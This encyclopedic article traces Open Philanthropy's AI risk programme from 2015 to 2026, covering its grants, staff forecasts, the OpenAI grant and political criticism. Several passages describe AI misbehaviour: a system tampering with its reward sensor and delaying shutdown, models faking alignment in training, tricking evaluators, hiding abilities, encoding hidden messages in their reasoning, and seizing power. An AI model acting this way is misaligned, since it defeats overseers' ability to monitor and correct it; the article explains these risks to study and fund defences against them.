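# Open Philanthropy's Focus Area Page on Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence

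## The case for the programme, 2015–2016

*Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* was a public web page where the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy explained, from about 2016, why it gave money to reduce dangers from AI and what work it hoped to support. The organisation has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. GiveWell (2017) says Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017. Good Ventures supplies most of the money but has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so Open Philanthropy finds and investigates the grants. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014.

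Open Philanthropy organises its giving by cause, meaning the field around a particular problem, such as preventing pandemics or reducing animal suffering. A focus area is a cause that it gives high priority and commits to for several years. Open Philanthropy considers the choice of focus areas the most important decision a philanthropist makes, and it judges causes on three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little others, especially other large donors, do about it. Tractability is whether a funder has clear ways to contribute to progress. A cause must be strong on some combination of these, so a high score on one can make up for a middling score on another.

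The organisation also accepts a great deal of failure, a policy it calls hits-based giving. In an April 2016 essay, Open Philanthropy compared two imaginary grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The two have the same expected value (0.1 × 5,000 = 500), and a funder who reasons this way will back a project that is more than 90% likely to fail if success would be big enough. The essay's historical model is the Rockefeller Foundation's research on crop yields, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution. A funder looking for the next such success cannot insist on strong evidence beforehand or defer to expert opinion, and outsiders will often think it overconfident and underinformed, which Open Philanthropy conceded might sometimes be true.

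### The first investigation and the first page

Open Philanthropy's staff began looking into AI in January 2014. They paused when they learned that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in Boston, was planning a conference on the subject. In early 2015 they still placed AI in a second tier of catastrophic risks, behind biosecurity. They thought the cause was highly important, but Elon Musk had just committed $10 million to research on it through the institute, and they could not yet tell what gaps would remain for another funder.

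GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a "shallow investigation" published in August 2015, opens with a warning that staff typically work on such an overview for a fixed amount of time, whether or not they have answered every question. Most of the argument concerned loss of control, the danger the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described in *Superintelligence* (2014). In one of Bostrom's illustrations, a factory AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible converts first the Earth and then growing parts of the universe into paperclips. The harm comes from intense pursuit of exactly the goal its programmers specified. Staff thought this particular scenario unlikely but the general pattern plausible. They drew an analogy with human evolution, in which a gain in intelligence that may be small on an absolute scale left many other species dependent on human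 decisions.

They thought misuse might be as important and was less studied. Governments might use machine learning to sift surveillance data. A country that expected a rival to automate its military strategy might act in ways that upset nuclear deterrence. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought this danger might be among the most serious and least examined.

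Staff also considered specific reasons for doubt. Losing control would seem to require a system with very broad abilities that also acts as an agent, choosing actions by their predicted consequences, and narrower tools might arrive first and change the situation entirely. A system with a bad goal might also hack itself and set its own reward to the maximum, which would make it useless rather than catastrophic. Staff still concluded that it was better to prepare, because the risk was plausible, the uncertainty was great and the stakes were very large.

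The evidence on crowding had become clearer. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of the investigation on its own site, notes that the Future of Life Institute had received about 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million (the focus-area page later took the same title). The institute planned to give out about $6 million in that round. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* explains that Open Philanthropy judged the good proposals to be worth more than the money available and so added $1,186,000. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* dates the grant to August 2015. The volume of applications is weak evidence of neglect, since researchers apply for most funding, but Open Philanthropy's judgement about the proposals' quality is stronger evidence.

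By the following spring, AI was a focus area. Open Philanthropy's *Global catastrophic risks* (2016), which a bibliography dates to 2 March, lists it beside biosecurity. The focus area page had two paragraphs and some links, one of them to a post from May 2016, so this wording is no older than that. Open Philanthropy copied the opening sentence word for word from the 2015 investigation. It wrote that machines might outperform people at many kinds of intellectual work, perhaps almost all, within a few decades, but warned that confident predictions were "difficult or impossible". It added that such advances could be extremely good, but could also do harm through misuse, accidents or damaging effects on society, and that the harm might plausibly amount to a global catastrophe.

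On the page, Open Philanthropy offered to support two kinds of work to address these three harms: technical research to reduce the risk of accidents, and strategic and policy work to improve society's preparedness for major advances in AI. The strategic and policy work was less clearly defined than the technical research and had to cover both misuse and societal effects. The page gave no probability, nor any argument for preferring this cause to others, and referred readers to the May post for that. Open Philanthropy rewrote the page years later.

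### The argument of May 2016

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, wrote the post. Open Philanthropy later said that he had co-founded the grantmaker and led it for many years before leaving in 2024. His background post of 6 May covered what sort of AI was at issue and how soon it might come, and the main post covered why a philanthropist should care.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which a system can meet in any of three ways:

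- It could do everything human scientists need to do, unaided, to develop some other technology that drives such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The definition is deliberately looser than "artificial general intelligence", the usual term for a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. A system that sped up science enormously and could do little else would qualify. The forecast could therefore come true in more ways.

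Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. Open Philanthropy later restated the estimate as at least 10% by 2036 and called the view very contentious.

Karnofsky based his estimate partly on surveys. The one he thought most useful asked researchers when there would be a 10% chance of machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person; the median answer was 2024 and the mean 2034. But he suspected that respondents had answered without much thought. He put much more weight on long discussions with three technical advisers, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, whom he described as close friends and relatively junior researchers. With three other early-career researchers, they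 drew up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could manage and AI could not. The list was not clearly long, many of the problems looked as though they might share solutions, and none clearly needed decades of trial and error. Taken together, the group's own estimates suggested a probability of at least 10%.

*Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, Karnofsky's main post, goes through the three tests in order. On importance, he expected progress in AI to be good on balance and thought the systems of 2016 posed few risks, but he saw greater risks in transformative AI. In the wrong hands, it could speed up the development of some enormously powerful technology, and the damage might be permanent. Accidents could happen if the goal programmers formally specified differed from the one they had in mind, or if a system failed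 to detect that its circumstances had changed. Such faults might appear only in complicated real situations, not in testing, and institutions racing each other to deploy might not take the time to look for them. His rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, given that people would work to prevent it, but perhaps likely enough to weigh heavily.

Economic disruption ranked lower. Karnofsky accepted that automation could worsen inequality and leave many people with worse jobs, but he expected the disruption to come gradually, with chances to respond, and to fall short of a global catastrophe. He also thought it somewhat less neglected than the other two dangers. The ranking was tentative, and it depended more than he acknowledged on the disruption being gradual. One of his own criteria for transformative AI was the ability to do most of the world's paid work, and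 he allowed elsewhere in the post that progress might be rapid and unexpected.

Karnofsky argued that the cause was neglected because, although companies and universities were spending heavily on AI, very little of the work concerned risks of this kind. The few organisations that did study them had little overlap with mainstream machine learning, whose researchers had no professional incentive to take part. Even less work was being done on policy. Karnofsky wanted institutions to work out how governments and companies should respond to different scenarios, and found few doing so. Musk, the largest private donor, had turned to OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale.

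Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. If transformative AI was decades off, its methods might differ so much from those of 2016 that early research would be wasted. He had come to worry less about this, partly because the objection was weaker if the technology arrived within 20 years, which was the scenario he most wanted to prepare for. Conversations with researchers had also persuaded him that some problems were worth working on regardless of when it arrived.

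### A problem a funder could pay for

His worked example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour brings in the most "reward", a number it receives at intervals from its surroundings. DeepMind's Atari player received the game score as its reward and learned to play many games very well. The only way to raise the number inside a video game is to play better. A more capable system acting in the wider world might instead alter the sensor that reports the reward so that it always shows the maximum.

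A hypothetical example shows why a system would learn to do this. Suppose the sensor can report anything from 0 to 1 at each step, and doing the job well earns an average of 0.7, or 700 over 1,000 steps. A system that earns nothing for 50 steps while it gets at the sensor, then earns 1 at each remaining step, ends with 950. Each further step for which people leave the sensor alone adds to the total, so the system also has an incentive to delay repair or shutdown. This is a correct solution to the problem as formally stated. It would also be hard to catch in advance, because a system that had no way to reach its sensor, or knew too little about the world to find one, would keep doing the job and look safe. The research task is to design a form of reinforcement learning in which the system pursues a real goal in the world that it can observe only indirectly, rather than the signal that stands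 in for that goal.

In 2015 staff had counted such self-hacking as a reason to worry less. Karnofsky adds that the machine would have an incentive to stop anyone from undoing the hack, which could make it dangerous rather than just useless. The problem also suited a grantmaker because researchers could start on it with existing methods. Even a partial answer might be a step towards later techniques, and the work would help build a community of people used to such questions.

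Karnofsky expected to look for grants in five categories:

- "shovel-ready" grants, which need little investigation, to organisations and researchers already working on these risks
- work on the most important technical problems behind accident risk, through academic centres, requests for proposals, workshops or support for individuals
- independent analysis of strategy and policy, including misuse
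- "pipeline building", meaning fellowships and similar programmes to produce more people who know both machine learning and the risks
- anything else that came up, including AI issues outside the main argument

Few grants of the first kind were available. For 2016, Karnofsky proposed to spend mainly senior staff time, which was scarcer than money.

### Soundings and reservations

Before publishing, Open Philanthropy discussed its argument with AI researchers it had no strong ties to, and sought out sceptics. It requested 35 conversations and had held 25. About three-quarters of these were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest were with students and junior researchers. Karnofsky reported general support for the plans and fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, and came away slightly more positive.

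The conversations make it less likely that the field was united in thinking the idea foolish, but they support little more than that. A few prominent researchers whom staff suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample leans towards the friendly. Most of those who did talk had spent little time on the question, so their general support doesn't test the 10% forecast. The conversations were also confidential and often short, so readers have only Karnofsky's summary.

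He listed his own reservations at the end of the post. One was that he and his colleagues might be in an echo chamber, since their closest advisers and the effective altruism community, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources, all leaned the same way. The essay on hits-based giving had already proposed a way to handle this problem, which was to disclose the connections, look for the best counter-arguments, get the views of colleagues without such ties, and then accept the remaining risk, because shutting out friends would mean losing some of the best ideas. This answer is only partly satisfying for AI, because the forecast rested above all on the judgement of friends.

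Another worry was that talk of AI danger would lead to alarming press coverage and premature regulation, which Karnofsky thought would probably do harm in 2016. He replied that the subject had already drawn enough attention to make hasty regulation a risk, and that careful public analysis could help even if it only made the case against acting yet. He accepted that early work might prove futile, but argued that foundations are good at patiently supporting a field as it grows, and that more people with the right knowledge would be useful later even if their first projects came to nothing.

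### From a small probability to a top priority

The argument depends most on the step from a modest probability to a place at the top of the list. Karnofsky had long resisted arguments like this. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written later in 2016, he recalled meeting donors who held that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make AI safety the best charity, and rejecting the idea. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's Mugging, in which a large enough imagined payoff can outweigh any probability, however poorly grounded.

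Karnofsky argued that his own case was different. He had investigated at length, and the investigation could have come out the other way, for instance if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied. And 10% is large enough to tell apart from smaller numbers; he gave 5% or less to the prospect that meat from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within the same 20 years. This is a good reply as far as it goes. It covers only the first of several factors:

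expected deaths prevented = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × deaths in the catastrophe

Here p₁ is the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, p₂ the chance that it leads to catastrophe if the funder does nothing, and p₃ the chance that the funder's early work prevents that catastrophe. Karnofsky gave a figure only for p₁. If p₁ is 10% and, purely for illustration, p₂ is 5% and p₃ is one in a thousand, then with seven billion lives at stake the expected number of deaths prevented is 35,000. A programme costing $100 million would have to prevent 50,000 to match the imaginary grants in the essay on hits-based giving, so it falls a little short. If p₃ were one in a hundred, the programme would prevent seven times the required number, but at one in ten thousand it would prevent less than a tenth of it. Counting future generations would put the programme above the threshold at almost any value of p₃, but this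 relies on the argument he had rejected.

It was also unclear who could correct a mistake. Until about 2012, Karnofsky took the lack of expert support as a sign that strong counter-arguments existed somewhere. He changed his mind after a fair test. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan *Superintelligence*, but it drew serious attention and, in his view, no compelling rebuttal. He concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise. That may well have been true, but it left his own circle as the main judge of whether an objection was any good. He was open about this, and told readers of the background post that he did not expect to convince them, because so much of his evidence came from conversations he had not documented.

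All this weakens the case for the ranking more than the case for the programme. Karnofsky wrote that without the 20-year estimate AI would probably still have been a focus area, but with a lower priority. He was also asking for a limited commitment at first, a year of unusual attention from senior staff followed by a formal review.

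## The programme grows while the page stays the same, 2017–2024

In a copy of the focus-area page from May 2024, Open Philanthropy reported more than 240 grants worth over $370 million. The main paragraph was unchanged from the early version, so eighteen months after the release of ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy still wrote that "the coming decades" might see substantial progress in AI. It had added the grant totals, a list of the staff in charge and a summary line at the top. The summary mentions misuse and accidents but omits the third danger in the main paragraph, harmful effects on society. This omission is consistent with the low rank Karnofsky had given to economic disruption. Most of the evidence for how the programme changed comes from talks, grant write-ups and staff reports.

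### Technical research

A year after Karnofsky's post, Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI, divided the dangers in a new way in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017). Misalignment risks arise if people cannot get influential AI systems to reliably do what their operators intend. Strategic risks arise from how governments and companies react to the prospect of transformative AI, for instance by using a lead for their own benefit or by racing each other, which also makes misalignment more likely.

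Dewey's plan for both was to build fields of professionals before anyone urgently needed them. Nobody can rerun the long-term future to see which grants helped, so he proposed tracking how the fields grew. He admitted that growth might be the wrong aim, but the programme could at least measure it.

Dewey wanted technical work on two problems, reward learning and reliability. Reward learning means getting a system to learn what people want by interacting with them, since most of what people care about is hard to measure. Reliability means making sure that a system trained in a narrow range of situations doesn't behave very differently in new ones. Academic machine learning already had people with the right skills, and Dewey thought money could supply what was missing: professors to host students, students who cared about the problems, and workshops where they could meet. His largest academic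 grants went to Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal.

Researchers disagreed about how hard alignment would be. Some told Dewey that developers would have to solve it anyway to make AI useful, while others saw many open problems that nobody knew how to start on. He argued that if the problems turned out to be easy, having built a field would still be a pretty good outcome. That is a fair reply to the worry about wasted effort, though the money could also have gone to other causes.

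By 2021 the programme could ask for something much more specific. On 28 October, Asya Bergal posted the *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, a request for proposals, meaning a public call that names the work a funder wants. Beckstead and Bergal offered up to $1 million over two years for projects on deep learning, the method behind today's large AI models. Karnofsky's worked example in 2016 had been a machine that tampers with its reward sensor. Beckstead and Bergal considered systems that get their reward from human evaluators, and listed four ways this could fail:

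- The task is too complex for people to judge the results well.
- The system learns to produce work that looks good to the evaluators but has bad consequences.
- The system behaves well in training, then keeps its abilities but pursues a different goal in new circumstances.
- The system behaves well in training on purpose, so that people will deploy it and it can pursue its real goal later.

Applicants had to explain how their results would help avoid such failures. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* puts the total awarded at $16.6 million and names 24 recipients, nearly all of them academics:

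| Research direction | What the call asked for | Named recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring and forecasting risks | Evidence of how dangerous behaviour changes as systems improve | 2 |
| Enhancing human feedback | Ways to give good reward signals on tasks that people struggle to judge | 7 |
| Interpretability | Understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks | 6 |
| Truthful and honest AI | Systems that avoid falsehoods and report accurately what they believe | 8 |
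| Other | | 1 |

The small number in the top row matters because Beckstead and Bergal hoped this work would produce stronger arguments for worrying about particular risks. Karnofsky's case had relied heavily on private conversations, whereas outsiders could have checked public measurements. It is unclear whether few people applied or few submitted strong applications.

### Governance

Dewey was much less sure how to build a field for strategic questions. He knew of no academic discipline whose members already understood machine learning, geopolitics and the history of technology, and he called the programme's grants in this area scattered and experimental.

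In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Luke Muehlhauser (2020) described a deeper difficulty, which was deciding what to aim for. His model of success was the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had paid for work on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons, the researchers briefed two senators, and the resulting law helped eliminate more than 7,600 warheads. Those foundations knew they wanted fewer loose weapons, but Muehlhauser could not say with confidence what to want for AI. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give the lead to countries with lower safety standards.

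He called this "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing, so it buys 40 units on average, at $25,000 each. If half of the 60% is really a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 10 units (0.4 × 100 − 0.3 × 100), at $100,000 each.

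Muehlhauser therefore favoured four kinds of grant:

- research into which goals would help, such as that of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)
- work towards the few goals that already looked good, such as better methods for checking that advanced systems are safe
- training and support for people entering the field
- advice to governments and companies

He had no fixed list of goals, because his views were still changing too fast.

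Open Philanthropy's largest governance grant, made in January 2019, gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Georgetown called it the largest American centre for AI and policy. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy argued that officials would soon face more demands for action on AI and would need good advice. It also thought that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can contribute to an arms race.

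One of Open Philanthropy's reservations was that CSET might attract regulation too early, though it trusted the centre to be careful. It also said it would have to reconsider its support if the founding director, Jason Matheny, left. Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency, left for the Biden White House in 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million. Including a further $8 million from January 2021, the centre had received about $102 million, more than a quarter of the total on the 2024 page.

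### Students and fellows

Dewey expected many of the best ideas to come from doctoral students who had started thinking about alignment early. The PhD fellowship he announced in 2017 took its first class in 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists a class for every year from then to 2022, with the last four costing about $7.5 million in total. Open Philanthropy also offered scholarships to people interested in policy, which Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers* describes as flexible support for exploring a career. Open Philanthropy gave GovAI $2.5 million over two years, partly to recruit and train newcomers, and helped fund MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers.

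Open Philanthropy also funded individuals directly. It gave $113,372 to a group of people for work and study, and in 2022 it gave $175,000 to Dewey, by then a former employee, for his alignment projects.

The programme's total probably omits some of this spending. Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* records about $1 million in January 2024 for a summer fellowship on AI risk in Cambridge, but lists it under a separate focus area for capacity building, which means increasing the number and skill of people in a field.

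### Staff revise the forecast

Karnofsky's colleagues later revisited his forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and worked on some of the factors he had left open. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* collects the results.

Joe Carlsmith had used four methods to estimate how much computing power it takes to match a human brain. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra used the brain as a reference point to estimate how much computing power it might take to train a system that could do the most important human work. She then projected when someone could afford to train one as algorithms improved, computing got cheaper and budgets grew. On the podcast AXRP (2021), she defined transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She put the chance of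 transformative AI at about 15% by 2036 and 50% by about 2050.

In 2022 Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 35% and moved her 50% date to about 2040. Her main reason was that she had imagined a system that could automate science in general, when automating most AI research might be enough. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist without AI's help, AI that sped up their research tenfold would cut that to one year.

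Carlsmith estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He broke the risk into a chain of conditions, including that people can build powerful systems with goals of their own, that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones, and that misaligned systems seek power and succeed in taking it from humanity. Multiplying his probabilities for the conditions gave about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. The method makes it easy to see where people disagree, but the probabilities are personal judgements, and modest changes to several of them change the result a lot.

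Tom Davidson's 2023 report concerned takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from useful to transformative. His model gave a median of about three years between AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them. That would leave little time for safety research after the danger became obvious, which is an argument for funding that research early.

In October 2024, Open Philanthropy said that these writings did not amount to an institutional view of AI and that "no such view exists". Staff disagreed with one another. Cotra argued in 2022 that an AI takeover was more likely than not if companies raced ahead with the most straightforward methods. Even with that condition, her view was much darker than Carlsmith's. Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the organisation deliberately funded people who disagreed about the risks,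 and once gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its own thinking.

A funder still can't decide how much to spend without making assumptions. Dewey's test in 2017 was whether work would be useful if human-level AI arrived within about 20 years. Moskovitz wrote in forum comments, some from 2023, that he considered catastrophic risks underfunded, partly because he had come to expect advanced AI sooner. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy of letting bad timelines and bad estimates of the danger control its funding, and invited readers to prove him wrong. The disclaimer doesn't address his complaint, which was about the beliefs that determined the funding.

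### The OpenAI grant

Short timelines were also a reason for the programme's most disputed grant. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years in general support. Karnofsky would join the board and oversee safety and governance work with one other member. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this proposal. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the money alone. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks, and a funder on its board could respond to unforeseen events.

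Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also said that it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the most suitable organisations "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". People employed by OpenAI may therefore have helped to identify OpenAI as the right partner, and disclosing the relationships does not remove that problem.

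Critics later objected that the grant had helped OpenAI race ahead. In the forum comments, Moskovitz put the chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought that without it, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and become a for-profit company somewhat sooner. He hoped the grant had slowed things down.

One critic replied that AI research is like drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of winning. Under those assumptions, an extra $30 million raises the chance of at least one win from 39% to 55% for a laboratory that could otherwise afford 50 draws. For one that could otherwise afford 500, the chance is above 99% even without the extra money. The objection depends on how much other money OpenAI could have found. Moskovitz pointed out that OpenAI's original backers had, at least in theory,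 promised up to $1 billion. He was defending his own donation, but he is probably right that the grant did little to speed up OpenAI.

This does not answer a different objection, which Benjamin Hoffman made in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He argued that if $30 million meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, namely Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety project. A reputation for safety could help a laboratory recruit and raise money even if the grant itself made no difference.

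The benefits are even harder to judge. Moskovitz said Karnofsky had pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but added that he was unsure what he could legally share. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped found a rival laboratory, Anthropic.

### Criticism in Washington

These ties became a political issue in October 2023. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, 2023), Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each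 had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

Bordelon quoted Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who feared that talk of extinction would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and other present harms. She thought that requiring developers of advanced AI to obtain licences would protect the companies that already led the field, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on its board. Bordelon also quoted Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, who said that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest.

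Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that it funded many policy groups that did not share its worries about catastrophe. He argued that licensing would burden the largest companies most, because smaller ones were not building such dangerous systems. He said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his investment into philanthropy. Levine also described the OpenAI grant as support for safety work, though Open Philanthropy itself had labelled it general support. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that Horizon did not select applicants for their views on long-term risk. But Bordelon found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though it added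 that it valued ideological diversity.

Fortune (2023) went further and called the influence covert, which is too strong because Open Philanthropy had published a list of fellows with their placements. Bordelon established that one funder had paid for more than a dozen fellows and supported several of the think tanks that Washington relied on for AI advice when the government had few experts of its own. He did not show that a fellow had changed a bill, and several offices said their fellows worked under senior staff or that the senator made the decisions. Raji's objection about priorities holds even if everyone involved acted in good faith.

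The dispute also shows how much views on regulation had changed around the programme. In 2019 Open Philanthropy feared early regulation and trusted Matheny's centre to be careful. By 2023 Matheny headed the RAND Corporation, a think tank, and was urging Congress to license advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that spring, and Levine was defending such rules to the press. AI had become much more capable in the meantime, which is a good reason to reconsider, but Open Philanthropy's focus-area page still had the same few words about improving society's preparedness.

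## A new text, open calls and a new name, 2025 to spring 2026

By May 2025 Open Philanthropy had rewritten the focus-area page. The old forecast had lagged behind the rest of Open Philanthropy's website since at least October 2024, when it introduced its staff's writings on AI and noted that many experts expected transformative AI earlier than they once had. A third version was in use by 20 March 2026, the date of the copy saved in Longterm Wiki's *Open Philanthropy*. By then the programme was called Navigating Transformative AI, and the page was on Coefficient Giving's site.

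| | Early text, still up in May 2024 | Copy from May 2025 | Copy from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "The coming decades" might see substantial progress | AI that outperforms people in nearly all intellectual domains is plausible "within a decade or two" | There is a "strong possibility" of this happening "soon" |
| Dangers | Misuse, accidents, harmful effects on society | Misuse, accidents, drastic societal change | Misuse, accidents, loss of control, drastic societal change |
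| Lines of work | Technical research; strategy and policy | The same, plus capacity building | Technical safety; governance and policy; capacity building; short-timelines special projects |
| Grants made | 240+ | 320+ | 480+ |

The date came closer and the language became more confident, but none of the versions gives a probability. When Open Philanthropy invited governance proposals, it wrote that AI could "soon" cause catastrophic harm and gave the next 15 years as an example. When it invited technical proposals, it wanted to prepare for the chance that AI could do most of today's office work in just a few years. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the page could take its "soon" to mean either a few years or 15.

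Capacity building was new to the page but not to the programme, which had paid for fellowships since 2018. The fourth line of work was more recent, and in the 2026 copy it is the job title of one of the four programme leads.

The grant count rose by about 80 in the year to May 2025 and by about 160 in the next ten months. The dollar totals are a poorer guide to growth. They rose from $370 million to $450 million between May 2024 and May 2025, but Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the organisation's 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and field-building at $168 million. Delays in publishing grants and the separate listing of capacity-building grants may explain some of the gap.

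The biggest change for outsiders was that they could now use the page to apply. In the May 2025 copy, Open Philanthropy listed open calls for technical research, governance and capacity building directly below its aims.

### The technical call

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* appeared in early 2025, with a deadline of 15 April. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. The call named 21 research areas, against four in 2021, and most grants would fall between $50,000 and $5 million. They could pay for anything from computing costs to a new research organisation. Open Philanthropy grouped the areas into five families and marked eight as favourites:

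| Family | Areas | Favourites | What researchers would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | One team makes a system obey safety rules, and another hunts for cases where it breaks them |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | Find out when models trick their evaluators, hide abilities or pretend to be aligned |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | Use a network's internal workings to predict, monitor or change its behaviour |
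| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | Develop theories that predict behaviour without anyone having to understand the whole model |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | Think more clearly about the risks, or propose new ways to align superintelligent systems |

One of the favourites concerns whether language models hide meaning in their written reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people can check those steps for signs of trouble, but this only works if the words mean what they appear to mean. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to find out when a model writes messages with a second meaning, either for its own later use or for another copy of itself, and how to catch and prevent this.

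Another favourite is research on how to estimate the chance of a disaster too rare to show up in testing. Suppose a model does something terrible once in a billion uses. Testers who try it a million times have a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but if the public uses it ten billion times, the failure will happen about ten times. Researchers would try to estimate the probability from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, instead of waiting for the failure.

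Open Philanthropy gave two motivations for the call. The first was that people might give AI agents with roughly human abilities real influence in business, government or the military. The second was superintelligence. Many current safety methods depend on the AI being unable to outwit the people checking it, so they would probably fail when the stakes were highest. Open Philanthropy thought better methods would need fundamental research, which can take decades to become useful. It argued that this research might still be ready in time, because AI might take many years to become dangerously superhuman, society might decide to slow down, or AI assistants might do much of the research themselves.

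Open Philanthropy's choice of topics leaned towards the first motivation. Seven of the eight favourites are in the first three families, where much of the work is experiments on existing models. It set a high bar for new plans for aligning superintelligence and encouraged applicants with several interests to choose something else. It admitted that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators already knew. That bias probably helped it avoid bad grants, but it also made funding least likely for the kind of research it said superintelligence would require.

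### Governance and capacity building

The governance call was open by early 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* names six areas:

- technical AI governance, meaning tools that make rules workable, such as tests for dangerous abilities or better security for a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned)
- policy development, meaning government proposals with enough detail for officials to debate and carry out
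- frontier company policy, meaning practices for the leading developers, such as incident reporting and outside audits
- international governance, including cooperation between the most important states
- law, including liability, antitrust and the drafting of good legislation
- strategic analysis and threat modelling, meaning research into how a catastrophe might happen and how soon

Open Philanthropy excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophe. A project on racial bias in hiring software, for example, would not have qualified, so the call did not address Deborah Raji's complaint that present harms were losing out. Open Philanthropy also discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims, and generally preferred researchers at established institutions to independent ones.

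The call reflects Muehlhauser's earlier uncertainty about which policies would be desirable. Open Philanthropy pointed to some that might be valuable, but thought most of them needed more development and debate. It also expected applicants to identify the main ways their project could fail or do harm. It called AI governance a bipartisan issue and welcomed proposals from across the political spectrum. It was still willing to fund congressional fellowships after the Politico controversy, and included the Horizon fellowship among its examples of fundable training programmes.

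The capacity-building calls were the broadest. *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, a notice on an effective altruism website, lists training, mentoring, events, groups and media projects. Both individuals and organisations could apply. A separate programme paid for graduate study, unpaid internships and career changes.

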